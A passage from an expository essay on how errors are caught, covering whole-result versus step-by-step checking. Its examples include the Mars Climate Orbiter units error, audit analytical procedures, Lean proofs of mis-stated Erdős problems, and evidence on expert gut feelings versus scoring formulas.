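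Tao also says that an experienced mathematician's argument can contain several small errors and still be sound overall, because the author knows roughly where it should be going. Someone without that sense can make one error and follow it, step by step, to complete nonsense. Intuition therefore lets the mathematician check the whole result throughout the work, and years of checking steps have made that intuition more reliable.

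But this training also makes the two checks less independent. A mathematician who learned a false lemma as a student may use it in a proof and also find the conclusion natural because of it. Rechecking the proof won't help much if the lemma still looks familiar. A colleague who has never relied on it is more likely to ask why it is true.

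## Which errors show in the final result and which stay hidden

When someone checks a final result against an independent estimate, as engineers do with rough calculations, an error shows only if it changes the result by more than the estimate's uncertainty. A smaller error stays hidden, even if it would be obvious to someone reading the step where it occurred.

### How large an error has to be

Suppose somebody understates one term of a total by a factor of *k*. If that term should make up a share *s* of the total, the total falls by

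*s* × (1 − 1/*k*).

If a term makes up 5% of the total, an error of a factor of 4.45 in it changes the total by 0.05 × (1 − 1/4.45), or about 4%. No rough estimate would reveal it. Even leaving the term out would lower the total by only 5%, well within the 10% that Schwinger and Heller accept. The term would have to make up about a quarter of the total before the same mistake reached their 20% threshold for suspicion.

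Overstating the term is easier to notice than understating it. Overstating it by a factor of 4.45 raises the total by 17%, and overstating it by a factor of ten raises the total by 45%. This is a problem for structural engineers because the error that is harder to notice, understating a load, is the one that makes a building unsafe.

Hidden errors don't always matter, since a safety margin may absorb them. Suppose an engineer can estimate the load on a structure to within 20%. If the structure can carry 50% more than its design load, the engineer should notice any error big enough to bring it down. If it can carry only 10% more, the engineer could miss a dangerous 15% understatement of the load. Hanson's case for rough estimates suits ordinary buildings, because design codes give them generous margins. It is weaker where margins are thin, or where the engineer checks a total but the danger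 lies in one part of it.

### The loss of Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA launched Mars Climate Orbiter on 11 December 1998 and lost contact with it on 23 September 1999, as it was entering orbit around Mars. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traces the loss to the units in one data file.

The spacecraft controlled its orientation with flywheels. Sunlight pressing on its lopsided solar panel gradually sped up the wheels, so small thrusters fired occasionally to let them slow down. Each firing also nudged the spacecraft slightly off course. Ground software calculated the size of each nudge, and the navigators used the result to work out the trajectory. The specification required newton-seconds, but the software produced pound-seconds. A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigators underestimated the effect of each firing by that factor.

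The firings were also 10 to 14 times more frequent than the navigators expected. Engineers had planned to turn the spacecraft over every day to cancel the effect of the sunlight, but later dropped the plan and didn't tell the navigators. Over nine months, the small errors added up to an approach about 170 kilometres too low. That is a tiny distance on a journey between planets, but it exceeded the navigators' margin of 146 kilometres. They were aiming for 226 kilometres above Mars, and the spacecraft needed to stay at least 80 kilometres up to survive.

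The navigators had noticed months earlier that something was wrong. Formatting errors made the files unusable for the first four months, so the navigators modelled the firings themselves, using times emailed by the contractor. They began using the files in April 1999, and within a week they could see that the figures understated the firings' effect on the trajectory.

It was hard to tell by how much, because the navigators measured the spacecraft's speed from the Doppler shift of its radio signal. That shift depends only on motion towards or away from Earth, and the thrusters pushed mostly sideways. If a thruster pushes at 80 degrees to the line of sight, for example, the Doppler shift reflects only cos 80°, or 17%, of the change in velocity.

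The navigators also got different trajectories depending on which data they used. Calculations from Doppler data alone consistently put the spacecraft closer to Mars than those that also used its measured distance. The team discussed the conflicts by email instead of filing a formal anomaly report, and nobody resolved them. In the last two weeks, estimates of the spacecraft's closest distance to Mars fell steadily.

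| When | Estimated lowest altitude |
|---|---|
| 8 September, when planning the last course correction | 226 km |
| In the week after the correction on 15 September | 150–170 km |
| About an hour before the engine fired on 23 September | As low as 110 km |
| After the loss, using corrected thruster data | 57 km |

The navigators knew roughly what result to expect, because they had just corrected the course to reach 226 kilometres. The shortfall of at least 56 kilometres a week later and the further drop to 110 kilometres were both strong signs of a fault, but 110 kilometres was still above the survivable minimum. The team discussed an emergency correction shortly before arrival, but had never prepared or tested one, and the programmed sequence for entering orbit left no time to send it and check the outcome. As with the sagging roof at Hartford, nobody had agreed in advance how large a discrepancy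 would require action. NASA advised the team flying the next spacecraft, Mars Polar Lander, to set specific criteria for making such a correction.

The navigators could see from the trajectory that something was wrong, but not that the cause was a mistake in units. Somebody comparing the file with its specification could have found the mistake quickly. On 27 September, the navigators met the spacecraft engineers to discuss the discrepancies, and the cause was found two days later. In NASA JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, Edward Stone, the laboratory's director, regretted the "inability to recognize and correct this simple error".

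Checking just the thruster figures might also have worked. The spacecraft's own software calculated the velocity changes in the correct units and sent them to Earth, but the navigators didn't know this until long after launch. The spacecraft's figures should have been about 4.45 times as large as those from the ground, a ratio that many engineers would recognise at once. According to NASA, comparing the figures with the tracking data early on might also have revealed the problem. An error that barely shows in a total can be obvious in the term where it occurs, so it helps to check important terms separately against independent figures.

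### What engineers find in a design

An error's size can differ greatly from its effect on the result, so researchers who measure how well people check need to record both. Stewart and Melchers did this for engineers in *Checking Models in Structural Design* (1989). They studied self-checking using engineering students' exam answers, and surveyed practising engineers about detailed and overview checking.

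In the survey of detailed checking, Stewart and Melchers planted several errors in wind-load calculations for a low-rise frame and had engineers check the calculations. They compared how well the engineers caught the errors with the size of each error, its effect on the design and the time spent checking. They concluded that existing models of checking were too simple.

Some of those models relate the chance of finding an error to checking time alone. In one by Kupfer and Rackwitz, the chance that an error survives shrinks exponentially with time, so if one hour reveals half the errors, a second reveals half of the rest, for a total of 75%. If instead half the errors are conspicuous, with a 90% chance of discovery in each hour, and half are obscure, with a 10% chance, the first hour still reveals 50%, but two hours reveal only 59%. Most of the errors left after the first hour are obscure,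 so checking for longer has the same weakness as having a second person repeat the same check. Similarly, in Stewart's simulation, misread tables and wrong choices from ranked lists made up 22% of the errors at first and 62% after the simulated designer had reworked unreasonable results.

To study overview checking, Stewart and Melchers asked respondents to judge whether a structural design was undersized, correct or oversized. More experienced respondents were no better at correctly judging that a design was safe, though they seemed better at choosing economical designs. Perhaps engineers who have seen many similar beams can recognise waste but can't see a shortfall in strength that doesn't change how a beam looks. Or perhaps judging safety in the survey took only knowledge that junior engineers already had.

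The finding seems to conflict with Hanson's test, in which practising engineers did much better than students. But much of the benefit of experience may come in the first few years of practice. *Checking Models in Structural Design* also describes the survey data as limited and the results as preliminary, so the lack of an effect of experience is a reason to test the idea again rather than assume that senior engineers add nothing.

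### Making the expectation more precise

Checkers can often make their expectations more certain by changing a single input and predicting how the result should change. An engineer may not know exactly how far a catapult should throw a ball, but may still be sure that pulling the arm back further should send it further. If the model predicts a shorter throw, something is wrong.

Savoie and Frey (2012), in *Detecting Mistakes in Engineering Models*, tested how much this helps. They asked engineers to improve a system's performance using a model, without telling them that it contained a planted mistake. One group changed one factor at a time. The other followed a fractional factorial design, an efficient plan for trials in which several factors change at once. Afterwards, 14 of the 27 engineers who had changed one factor at a time identified the mistake without help, but only one of the 27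 in the other group did.

Simple arithmetic suggests why. In a typical plan of this kind, with seven factors and eight trials, any two trials differ in four factors. If an engineer can predict the effect of each factor to within *u*, and the errors in those predictions are independent, the combined prediction is accurate only to within √4 × *u*, or 2*u*. The engineer also has to add four effects mentally, some of which may cancel out, and may not form any expectation. In video recordings, the two groups differed significantly in how often the engineers looked surprised by the model's results, which supports this explanation.

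Knowledge of the subject also helped, but the choice of plan had a larger effect. The participants were improving a design rather than looking for errors, so 52% and 4% are how often they noticed a mistake by chance during other work. Engineers who deliberately checked the model might do better with either plan.

### Expectations in auditing

Auditors have made the visibility condition a formal rule. They often use analytical procedures, which compare recorded amounts with amounts expected from other information, such as last year's figures or the number of employees. International Standard on Auditing 520 sets out what they must do before relying on such a comparison as evidence.

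The auditor has to consider whether the data behind the expectation are reliable, and whether the expectation is precise enough to reveal a material misstatement, one large enough to affect decisions based on the accounts. The auditor must also decide how large a difference from the expectation to accept without investigating. If the actual difference is larger, the auditor has to ask management for an explanation and obtain evidence to support it. Near the end of the audit, the standard also requires the auditor to check whether the accounts as a whole fit what the auditor knows about the business.

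Suppose a company has 200 employees with an average salary of £40,000, so its payroll should be about £8 million. If that estimate is accurate to within 3%, an auditor can use it to detect an error of more than £240,000. This is precise enough if only errors above £400,000 are material. If an error of £100,000 is material, the auditor needs a better estimate or must examine individual payments, which auditors call a test of details.

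Estimating shorter periods can reveal errors that an annual estimate would hide. Law and Willett, in *The Ability of Analytic Review Procedures to Signal Transaction Errors*, ran computer simulations and found that analytical procedures perform worse when the data are noisier, but that modelling the underlying business in more detail seems to make up for this. For example, an auditor's monthly estimates for a company with sales of about £1 million a month might typically be off by £50,000. If these errors are independent, the annual estimate is typically off by √12 × £50,000, or about £173,000. A false sale of £120,000 is smaller than the typical annual error but 2.4 times the typical monthly error.

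The check that makes errors more visible also flags some correct figures. If the auditor investigates every month that differs from the estimate by more than £100,000, and the estimate's errors follow a bell curve, about 5% of correct months will cross the limit. Over a year of correct figures, there is a 43% chance that at least one month will cross it. The auditor then has to spend time explaining an ordinary fluctuation.

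Several researchers have counted which procedures first lead auditors to errors. Hylas and Ashton examined 281 errors that required adjustments to financial statements on 152 audits, and found that auditors had discovered a large share of them through analytical procedures and discussions with the client. In a later set of 368 adjustments on 186 audits, auditors found about half through analytical procedures, inquiries and expectations based on the previous year's errors. According to Swan, auditors have claimed since 1982 that analytical procedures first identify more than 40% of all errors.

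These figures support judging the whole first, especially since such procedures cost little. But Messier (1982), in *Discussant's Response to Audit Detection of Financial Statement Errors*, raised two problems with Hylas and Ashton's results. Analytical procedures were as good at finding small errors as large ones, although one would expect them to reveal mainly large ones. The only explanation Messier offered was that the small errors may still have been material. Also, the auditors may have known from earlier audits where a company's controls were weak, and found errors by looking there rather than by noticing odd numbers.

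The order of the checks also affects how many errors each one finds. Suppose there are 100 errors, analytical procedures catch 40% of the errors they meet, tests of details catch 60%, and the two miss errors independently. If the analytical procedures come first, they find 40 errors and the tests of details find 36 of the remaining 60, so analytical procedures account for 53% of the 76 errors found. If the tests of details come first, analytical procedures find only 16 of the 76, or 21%. A count of which check found each error first therefore can't show which check has the higher catch rate.

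The counts also leave out errors that everyone missed. Caster, Massey and Wright, in *Research on the Nature, Characteristics, and Causes of Accounting Errors*, point out that earlier researchers studied mainly the errors auditors had found and assumed these were representative. Hidden errors are the least likely to enter such a sample. Deliberate errors may be even harder to find, because a dishonest manager who knows roughly what the auditor expects can keep the false figures close to it. Messier warned against relying on Hylas and Ashton's finding that only 4% of the errors in their sample were intentional, since ordinary audit procedures may be ineffective against manipulation.

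### Errors that leave the answer right

An error can also leave the final result exactly right. A programmer who writes 2 × *x* instead of *x*² will get the correct answer when *x* is 0 or 2. Someone who tests the program only with those numbers will see nothing wrong, but anybody who reads the line and knows its purpose can spot the mistake.

Faults in real programs can stay hidden in the same way until an unusual input exposes them. One program in Knight and Leveson's experiment was wrong on 97 of a million random inputs. Even someone who knew every correct answer would have had only about a 9% chance of seeing a failure when checking its output on 1,000 random inputs.

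Two errors can also cancel out. Suppose an engineer leaves one of the office block's eight floors out of the model and also enters a load of 11.4 kN per square metre instead of 10. The model's total is 7 × 1,200 × 11.4 = 95,760 kN, only 0.25% below the correct 96,000. A colleague who notices the wrong load and corrects it will see the total drop to 84,000, much further from the estimate. If the colleague trusts the estimate too much, they may think the correction was a mistake and undo it. Once somebody has found an error, a close match with the estimate is therefore not a good reason to stop checking for others.

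When a proof of a true theorem contains a mistake, as in Proof 6, the false argument about primes, the mistake doesn't show in the final result. It can still do harm if somebody reuses the false step in an argument where it leads to a false conclusion.

Spreadsheet formulas can cause the same trouble. In the builder's bid, the mistake about benefits is hard to see because much of the cost is brick. If the builder reuses the spreadsheet for a job that is all labour, the same formula makes the bid more than 8% too low. How well an error is hidden depends on what people use the work for. A one-off calculation may need only a correct answer, but a template, a piece of software or a lemma also needs correct steps, because nobody knows which cases it will have to handle later.

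### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Every step may be right even though the result answers a different question from the one intended. This is especially clear in formal proofs, where a computer can rule out mistakes in the steps but can't check whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician had in mind.

Small conventions can make a formal statement differ from its intended meaning. The natural numbers in Lean, a widely used proof assistant, have no negative values, so subtracting 100 from 1 gives 0. Someone might write *a* − *b* ≤ 5 to mean that *a* and *b* differ by at most 5. This holds in Lean for *a* = 1 and *b* = 100, because 0 is less than 5. A theorem with this conclusion could have a valid proof without showing that the two numbers are close.

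A statement can also be true because its conditions are impossible to meet. It is easy to prove that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes. Asking for one example that meets the conditions exposes this quickly.

In late November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system made by Harmonic, produced a Lean proof for problem 124 in an online collection of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem is about writing large numbers as sums of distinct powers of several bases. Early announcements described it as a conjecture that had been open for nearly 30 years, but Erdős had posed more than one version. Aristotle proved a version that allows the power *d*⁰ = 1 for each base *d*, and the proof was simple. It didn't settle the harder version, which Erdős and three colleagues published in 1996 and which allows only higher powers. The computer had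 checked the proof correctly, but people had misunderstood which version it solved.

Problem 728 in the same collection is trivial as worded because a condition is missing. It asks for infinitely many whole numbers *a*, *b* and *n* such that *a*! × *b*! divides *n*! × (*a* + *b* − *n*)!, where *n*! means the product of all whole numbers from 1 to *n*. Both *a* and *b* must be at least a small fixed fraction of *n*, and their sum must exceed *n* by more than a multiple of log *n*. If *a* = *n*, both products equal *n*! × *b*!, so the first divides the second, and *b* can be as large as necessary. The version that AI systems solved in January 2026, with a proof in Lean, rules this out by also requiring *a* and *b* to be smaller than *n* by a fixed fraction.

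Differences like these are common even in material researchers use to test AI systems. In 2025, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh reviewed miniF2F, a set of competition problems written in both ordinary language and Lean, and found discrepancies between the two versions for more than half of the problems. Some were simplifications rather than outright errors, but a system that proves a simplified statement hasn't solved the original problem.

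Somebody has to compare the final statement with the original request to catch a wrong question. This is a whole-result check, and checking the proof more carefully can't replace it. A statement is usually far shorter than its proof, so reading it closely takes little effort. Readers can try simple cases, such as *a* = *n* in problem 728, and ask whether the proof was suspiciously easy. The people who wrote the statement may read their intended meaning into it, so it helps to have somebody else explain in ordinary language what it requires.

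### Which check catches which error

The table shows which check should catch each kind of error. Some entries follow from how the checks work, while others are based on experiments or individual cases.

| Kind of error | Example | Whole-result check | Step-by-step check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Typing $200 for $2 | Catches it if the result moves by more than the uncertainty | Catches it if the checker recalculates or returns to the source |
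| Masked error | A wrong formula for a small part of the cost | Misses it, unless the checker tests that part separately | Best chance of catching it |
| Cancelling errors | A missing floor and an overstated load | Misses them while they cancel | Can catch each one, though correcting only one makes the total worse |
| Omission | Forgetting a second worker | Catches it if the missing part is large | Catches it if the checker knows what should be there |
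| Wrong assumption | Assuming braces every 15 feet when they are 30 feet apart | Catches a large effect if the expectation doesn't share the assumption | Catches it if the checker questions the assumption instead of just following from it |
| Wrong question | A valid proof of an unintended statement | Catches it if the checker returns to the original request | Misses it if the checker tests only the steps |

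The table doesn't give catch rates because nobody seems to have measured both checks on all six kinds of error in the same work. The spreadsheet experiments measured how well people find errors by rereading, and Savoie and Frey measured how often engineers noticed one mistake while using a model. These results can't be compared fairly because the tasks, people and errors differed.

In a better experiment, researchers would copy correct designs or calculations and plant one kind of error in each copy, or a pair of errors when testing errors that cancel out. They would randomly assign some checkers to judge the result and others to go through the steps, and give both groups the same amount of time. Both groups would need the original request, because without it nobody could tell that the work answered the wrong question. Both should also receive some correct copies, so that the researchers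 can measure false alarms and the checkers can't assume that every copy is faulty.

The experiment would need about 93 checkers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 50% and 70% at the usual 5% significance level. If each person checked one example of every kind of error, 186 people could cover the whole table, compared with the 54 in Savoie and Frey's experiment. Reliable comparisons between kinds of error would take several examples of each, because a single planted slip may happen to be easy to see. The researchers should also vary each error's size separately from its effect on the result, as Stewart and Melchers did when they compared the two in their wind-load survey. They could then find out whether people miss small effects because the result looks normal or because they don't understand the step that caused them.

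## When an expert's overall impression can be trusted

Sometimes a checker has only an overall impression that something is wrong, and no estimate to compare the result with. Most of the evidence on whether to act on such impressions comes from medicine. Serious illnesses usually become apparent eventually, so researchers can compare what happened to patients with what their doctors felt at the time.

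### Two conditions for reliable intuition

Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), started from opposite views of experts. Gary Klein, a psychologist, had studied commanders of firefighting crews, who usually thought of a single plan, imagined how it would work, and went ahead unless they saw a problem. Researchers with a similar outlook had studied nurses in intensive care for newborns, who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests showed it. At first the nurses couldn't explain how. Interviewers took them through particular cases and identified the signs they were using. Some weren't yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults.

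Daniel Kahneman's doubts went back to his own work in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training. He felt sure he could tell how well each would do. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as strongly afterward that he understood each candidate.

To their surprise, the two agreed about most things. Both accept that expert intuition is a form of recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back something the expert has learned, even if they can't name the cue. Intuition can be reliable only if the surroundings are regular enough to contain signs that go with the outcome, and the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback to learn those signs. A burning building probably gives some sign before it collapses. A share price gives no public sign that it is about to rise, because traders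 would already have acted on it.

Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein mention a doctor in the early 20th century who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. The doctor checked each suspicion by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing hands between patients, and so gave them the disease.

As with the bat-and-ball puzzle, feeling sure proves little, because confidence depends largely on how well the available information fits together, and flimsy information can fit together well. Experts can be good at noticing that a case is unusual, but they have no special ability to tell where their judgements come from. A colleague deciding whether to trust an expert's hunch should therefore ask how often the expert has seen such cases and learned how they turned out.

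The same expert's overall impression may be trustworthy for one task but not for another. Auditors, for example, may be skilled with figures such as unpaid invoices but much less good at recognising signs of fraud.

### Doctors' gut feelings about sick children

Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues tested doctors' gut feelings in *Clinicians’ gut feeling about serious infections in children* (2012). Family doctors and community paediatricians in Flanders saw 3,890 children with an acute illness. At the end of each visit, before any test results, the doctor recorded whether the child seemed seriously ill on examination, and whether they had a gut feeling that something was wrong, even if they didn't know why. The researchers then used hospital records to find out which children had been admitted with a serious infection.

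The most useful group for judging the gut feeling is the 3,369 children whom the doctors had assessed as not seriously ill.

| Gut feeling that something was wrong | Serious infection | No serious infection |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or unsure | 2 | 44 |
| No | 4 | 3,319 |

The catch rate was 33% and the false alarm rate was 1.3%. A child who gave the doctor a bad feeling had about a one in 23 chance of a serious infection, compared with one in 560 for the whole group. The feeling was informative, and 44 false alarms are acceptable if the doctor responds by taking a second look. Van den Bruel and colleagues recommend a full examination, advice from a more experienced doctor, and clear instructions to the parents about what to watch for.

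This result depends on only six sick children, and the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from 4% to 100%. Doctors also referred children more often when they had a gut feeling, and the extra hospital tests may have found infections that would otherwise have been missed. This matters less for the children in the table, because the doctors had first judged them not to be seriously ill.

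The feeling had causes, even if the doctors couldn't always name them. By far the most important feature of the visit itself was a parent's concern that this illness was different from earlier ones. Drowsiness, a child who didn't laugh, and unusual breathing also contributed. This fits the idea of intuition as recognition, and it suggests that part of the doctor's intuition came from the parent, who knows what is normal for a child the doctor may have met only a few times.

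Doctors can also learn the wrong signs. They were less likely to have a bad feeling about a child with diarrhoea, which usually comes from a minor illness but can be a symptom of sepsis.

More experienced doctors had fewer gut feelings, and theirs were no more accurate. Van den Bruel and colleagues think this is because doctors gradually learn to include the same signs in their ordinary assessment. Lack of feedback may also explain why accuracy didn't improve. At the rate in this study, a doctor who assesses 500 children a year as not seriously ill will be wrong about one of them. That leaves very few cases to learn from, even if the hospital always tells the doctor what happened.

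Later results are less encouraging. *Value of parental concern and clinician’s gut feeling* (2019) reports that doctors more often had a bad feeling about children who turned out to have a serious bacterial infection, but that the feeling was of limited value in predicting one, especially when it came from trainees. A feeling of reassurance was more useful, because it did predict that a child had no such infection.

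A much larger English study, *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* (2018), followed 8,394 children with coughs and respiratory infections. A gut feeling made doctors more likely to prescribe antibiotics or send the child to hospital. But after the researchers adjusted for other factors, it didn't predict whether the child would come back in a worse state.

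That is weaker evidence against gut feelings than it seems. The adjustment controlled for signs such as pallor and wheezing, which had helped cause the feeling, so the comparison measures only what the feeling added to those signs. The antibiotics may also have kept some children from getting worse, which would make a correct warning look like a false alarm. The same problem arises whenever people act on a warning. If an engineer strengthens a beam that looked too thin, nobody finds out whether it would have failed.

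### Half a second with a mammogram

Radiologists can also tell that something is wrong without knowing where. In experiments by Evans and colleagues, radiologists and novices saw mammograms for between a quarter of a second and two seconds. Some contained subtle abnormalities that even experts find hard to locate when they have plenty of time. According to *Finding cancer in mammograms*, only the radiologists did better than chance. The radiologists' scores correspond to choosing the abnormal image from a pair about 69% of the time after a quarter of a second, compared with 50% for guessing, and at most about 76% of the time after two seconds.

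After seeing the images for half a second, the radiologists also had to mark the abnormality's location on a blank outline of the breasts, and they did this no better than chance. Evans and colleagues concluded that the first impression comes from the image as a whole and contains no information about location. Similarly, the sagging roof at Hartford showed that something was wrong with the frame but not which part.

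A radiologist's overall impression may not depend on a visible tumour. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer*, showed 23 radiologists mammograms from women who later developed breast cancer. Other radiologists had reported these images as normal, and some contained no visible sign of cancer. The 23 radiologists could still detect something abnormal at a glance. *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists’ first impression* (2023) suggests that they may be responding to the texture of the image.

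More time doesn't seem to strengthen this signal. Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021), in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, found no consistent difference between viewing for half a second and viewing without a time limit. The radiologists again beat untrained observers, but their signal was too weak for a hospital to use in deciding who has cancer. It might help to decide which images need another careful reading.

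To serve as a check on the careful reading, the first impression should catch cancers that the careful reading misses. *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans* (2021) describes an experiment in which 19 radiologists rated the same images twice, once after half a second and once under normal conditions. For the images with cancer, the correlation between the two ratings was only 0.01. Independent checks should have a low correlation, but random numbers would also have a correlation of about zero with the careful reading, so the first impression is useful only if it also provides information about whether cancer is present.

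A second experiment suggests that it is. When the researchers averaged the first impressions of 53 radiologists, an image with cancer scored higher than a normal one 76% of the time, compared with 79% for a deep learning program that analysed the images in detail. However, averaging removes much of the inconsistency in individual ratings, so a single radiologist's first impression would probably be less accurate. The set of images was also small, and the margin of error on the 76% runs from 62% to 86%.

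### Overall judgement and scoring rules

The obvious alternative to a doctor's overall judgement is a written rule that adds up points. Researchers have compared the two for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The condition can be fatal, but its main symptoms, breathlessness and chest pain, also have many harmless causes.

van Maanen, Martens and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy of physicians’ intuitive risk estimation*, pooled the records of 20,770 patients from 16 studies. In each study, doctors had said whether they thought an embolism was the most likely diagnosis. When they said yes, 29% of patients had one, and when they said no, 9% did. The doctors' judgement was about equally useful for men and women, in hospitals and in general practice, and for patients with and without other risk factors.

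Results varied much more between studies. A yes from the doctor made an embolism 1.5 times as likely in one study and nearly eight times as likely in another, and van Maanen and colleagues couldn't fully explain why. In some hospitals, the doctors may already have seen the result of a blood test, which would make their judgement look better than it was.

The pooled figures don't include a comparison with scoring rules. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) gives results from a study in which Runyon and colleagues compared doctors' judgement with the Wells score in 2,477 emergency patients. The Wells score is a widely used rule that gives points for factors such as a fast heartbeat, recent surgery or coughing up blood.

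| Method | Patients | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' judgement, van Maanen and colleagues | 20,770 | 74% | 39% |
| Doctors' judgement, Runyon and colleagues | 2,477 | 69% | 28% |
| Wells score, Runyon and colleagues | 2,477 | 62% | 25% |

The direct comparison doesn't show either method to be clearly better. The doctors caught slightly more embolisms than the Wells score and raised slightly more false alarms, as would happen if both methods were equally accurate and the doctors were a little more cautious. Of the patients the doctors classed as low risk, 2.6% had an embolism, compared with 3.0% of those the Wells score classed as low risk.

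The two methods overlap, because one item in the Wells score is the doctor's own opinion that an embolism is more likely than any other diagnosis. This item is worth three points, enough on its own to take a patient out of the low-risk group. *Which Is More Valuable in the Diagnosis of Pulmonary Thromboembolism?* (2025) found that the Wells score did better than two other scores, and suggests that this item may be the reason.

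A rule can still be safer for beginners. *Diagnosis of Pulmonary Embolism* (2024), a review of the evidence, concludes that experienced doctors' judgement has matched the scores in a few studies, but that inexperienced doctors' accuracy is uncertain. Doctors who rely on judgement alone tend to overestimate the risk and send more patients for scans.

### Meehl's case for formulas

The strongest evidence against relying on experts comes from a much wider set of comparisons between experts and simple formulas. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which both predicted the same outcomes, such as students' grades or whether a prisoner would break parole. The formulas did at least as well as the experts in nearly all of them. In one 1943 study, counsellors predicted new college students' grades after interviewing them and reading their test scores and an eight-page form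 about their lives. A formula that used only an aptitude score and high school grades did about as well for women and better for men.

*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes a later review of 136 studies, which Grove and colleagues published in full in 2000. According to Kahneman and Klein, the final count was 63 studies in which the formula was clearly better, 65 with no real difference and eight in which the experts did better. A clear difference meant something like 60% correct predictions against 50%. In most of the studies, the experts had all the information the formula used and more, and their experience made little or no difference. The eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common.

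An expert's overall impression can be unreliable partly because people are inconsistent. In a study by Goldberg, 29 clinicians used the results of a personality test to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg worked out how much weight each clinician gave to each part of the test, and used those weights to make a formula for each clinician. On new cases, the formulas were nearly always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on, because they applied the same weights every time.

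This supports sanity checks over overall impressions, because a stated criterion gives the same answer each time it is applied to the same case. But the 136 studies are mostly about predicting illness and human behaviour, where even the best signs are weak. Kahneman and Klein point out that none of the studies showed experts missing a strong, reliable sign that the formula used. A support reaction that is a tenth of the building's weight is a strong sign, and an experienced engineer is unlikely to need a formula to notice it.

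Grove and Meehl also accept that a formula can include an expert's intuitive rating among its inputs, as the Wells score does. They object to letting the expert decide how to combine all the inputs.

### The broken leg

Meehl himself described a case in which the expert should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, but the professor broke a leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. The formula doesn't include broken legs because they are too rare, but anyone who knows about this one should ignore the prediction.

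Experts often use this example to defend their own exceptions. Grove and Meehl reply with arithmetic. Suppose a formula gets 700 of 1,000 yes-or-no predictions right, an expert gets 650 right, and they disagree on 200. Exactly one of them is right in each disagreement, so the formula must be right in 125 and the expert in 75. The expert would have done better by always following the formula. Experts tend to miss this because they remember the cases where they were right and the formula was wrong, and forget the opposite ones.

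This doesn't prove that real broken legs are rare or that experts misjudge them. The expert may have overruled the formula 40 times because of a decisive fact and been right in 30 of those cases. The other 160 disagreements may have come from weighing the ordinary evidence inconsistently, with the expert right in only 45, which still gives a total of 75 correct. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of disagreement. They suggested that experts should set a high threshold for overruling a formula.

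The professor's cast is a good reason to reject a prediction about the professor's plans because anyone can see it and everyone agrees on how a cast affects a person's plans. A reviewer who knows that an office block will have a swimming pool on the roof has an equally good reason to reject a weight estimate that allows only for desks and people. A reviewer who merely feels that the building is heavier than it looks does not have such a good reason, though the feeling may justify checking for something the estimate left out, such as a pool.

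### Forecasting which findings will hold up

*Predicting replicability* (Gordon and colleagues, 2021) pooled four projects in which researchers bought and sold bets on whether 103 published findings in the social and behavioural sciences would hold up when other teams repeated the studies. The final price of each bet served as the group's forecast, and these forecasts were right 73% of the time. Roughly half of the findings held up, so guessing would have been right about half the time.

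Researchers can often recognise a doubtful finding without redoing the study, but they are wrong about one time in four. The forecasts combined the judgements of many people who could read the original papers, so they don't show how accurate one referee's first impression would be. Findings with weaker statistical evidence were less likely to hold up, and a simple rule could also use the strength of that evidence to identify doubtful findings.

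### Which checkers get useful feedback

Many kinds of finished work meet the first of Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Buildings, proofs and programs follow strict rules, so faults in them often leave signs that an expert could learn to recognize. The second condition is harder to meet, because checkers seldom find out about the errors they miss.

Suppose a structural engineer reviews 50 designs a year, five of which contain a serious error, and catches three of the errors. Safety margins hide most of the errors that get through, so perhaps one in 20 is ever discovered. At two misses a year, the engineer learns of one every ten years. But when the engineer raises a false alarm, the designer will usually explain within days why the design was right. With feedback like this, an engineer could easily learn to raise fewer objections without getting better at finding errors.

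Kahneman and Klein name engineers among the professionals who get clear feedback and know the limits of their expertise. That is probably true when engineers design something, because a beam that doesn't fit causes trouble on site and a wasteful one costs the client money. It is less true when they judge whether somebody else's design is strong enough, and in Stewart and Melchers' survey more experienced engineers were no better at making that judgement.

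Mathematicians get excellent feedback on their own ideas, because a counterexample can refute one in minutes. They get very little feedback as referees, because they rarely hear about errors they missed. Experts on P versus NP do learn whether famous claimed proofs held up, but nearly all of them were wrong. Somebody who rejected every one without reading it would have almost the same record, so an expert's record is little evidence of their ability to recognise the rare correct proof.

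Of the checkers in the earlier examples, software inspectors probably get the best feedback. Testing starts soon after they finish and shows them specific errors they missed, as it did at Aetna. Radiologists wait longer, because a cancer they overlook may not show up until the next screening.

### Records that would settle the question

Grove and Meehl point out that an organisation can find out how good its experts' judgements are, without changing how they work, by counting the hits and misses. To do this for whole-result checks, the checker would write down a verdict before reading the steps, with a probability that the result is wrong and any reason for thinking so. Somebody would later record whether the result was wrong.

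Errors in work that passed are difficult to count. Waiting for failures takes too long, but a second team can examine a random sample in detail. Suppose a reviewer flags 40 designs and passes 400. The team examines all 40 flagged designs and finds that 30 are faulty, then examines a random 80 of the 400 and finds four more. That suggests about 20 of the passed designs are faulty, so the reviewer caught about 30 out of 50, or 60%. This estimate is rough because the sample included only four faulty designs.

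A good estimate needs many faulty results. To measure a catch rate of about 50% to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² ≈ 96

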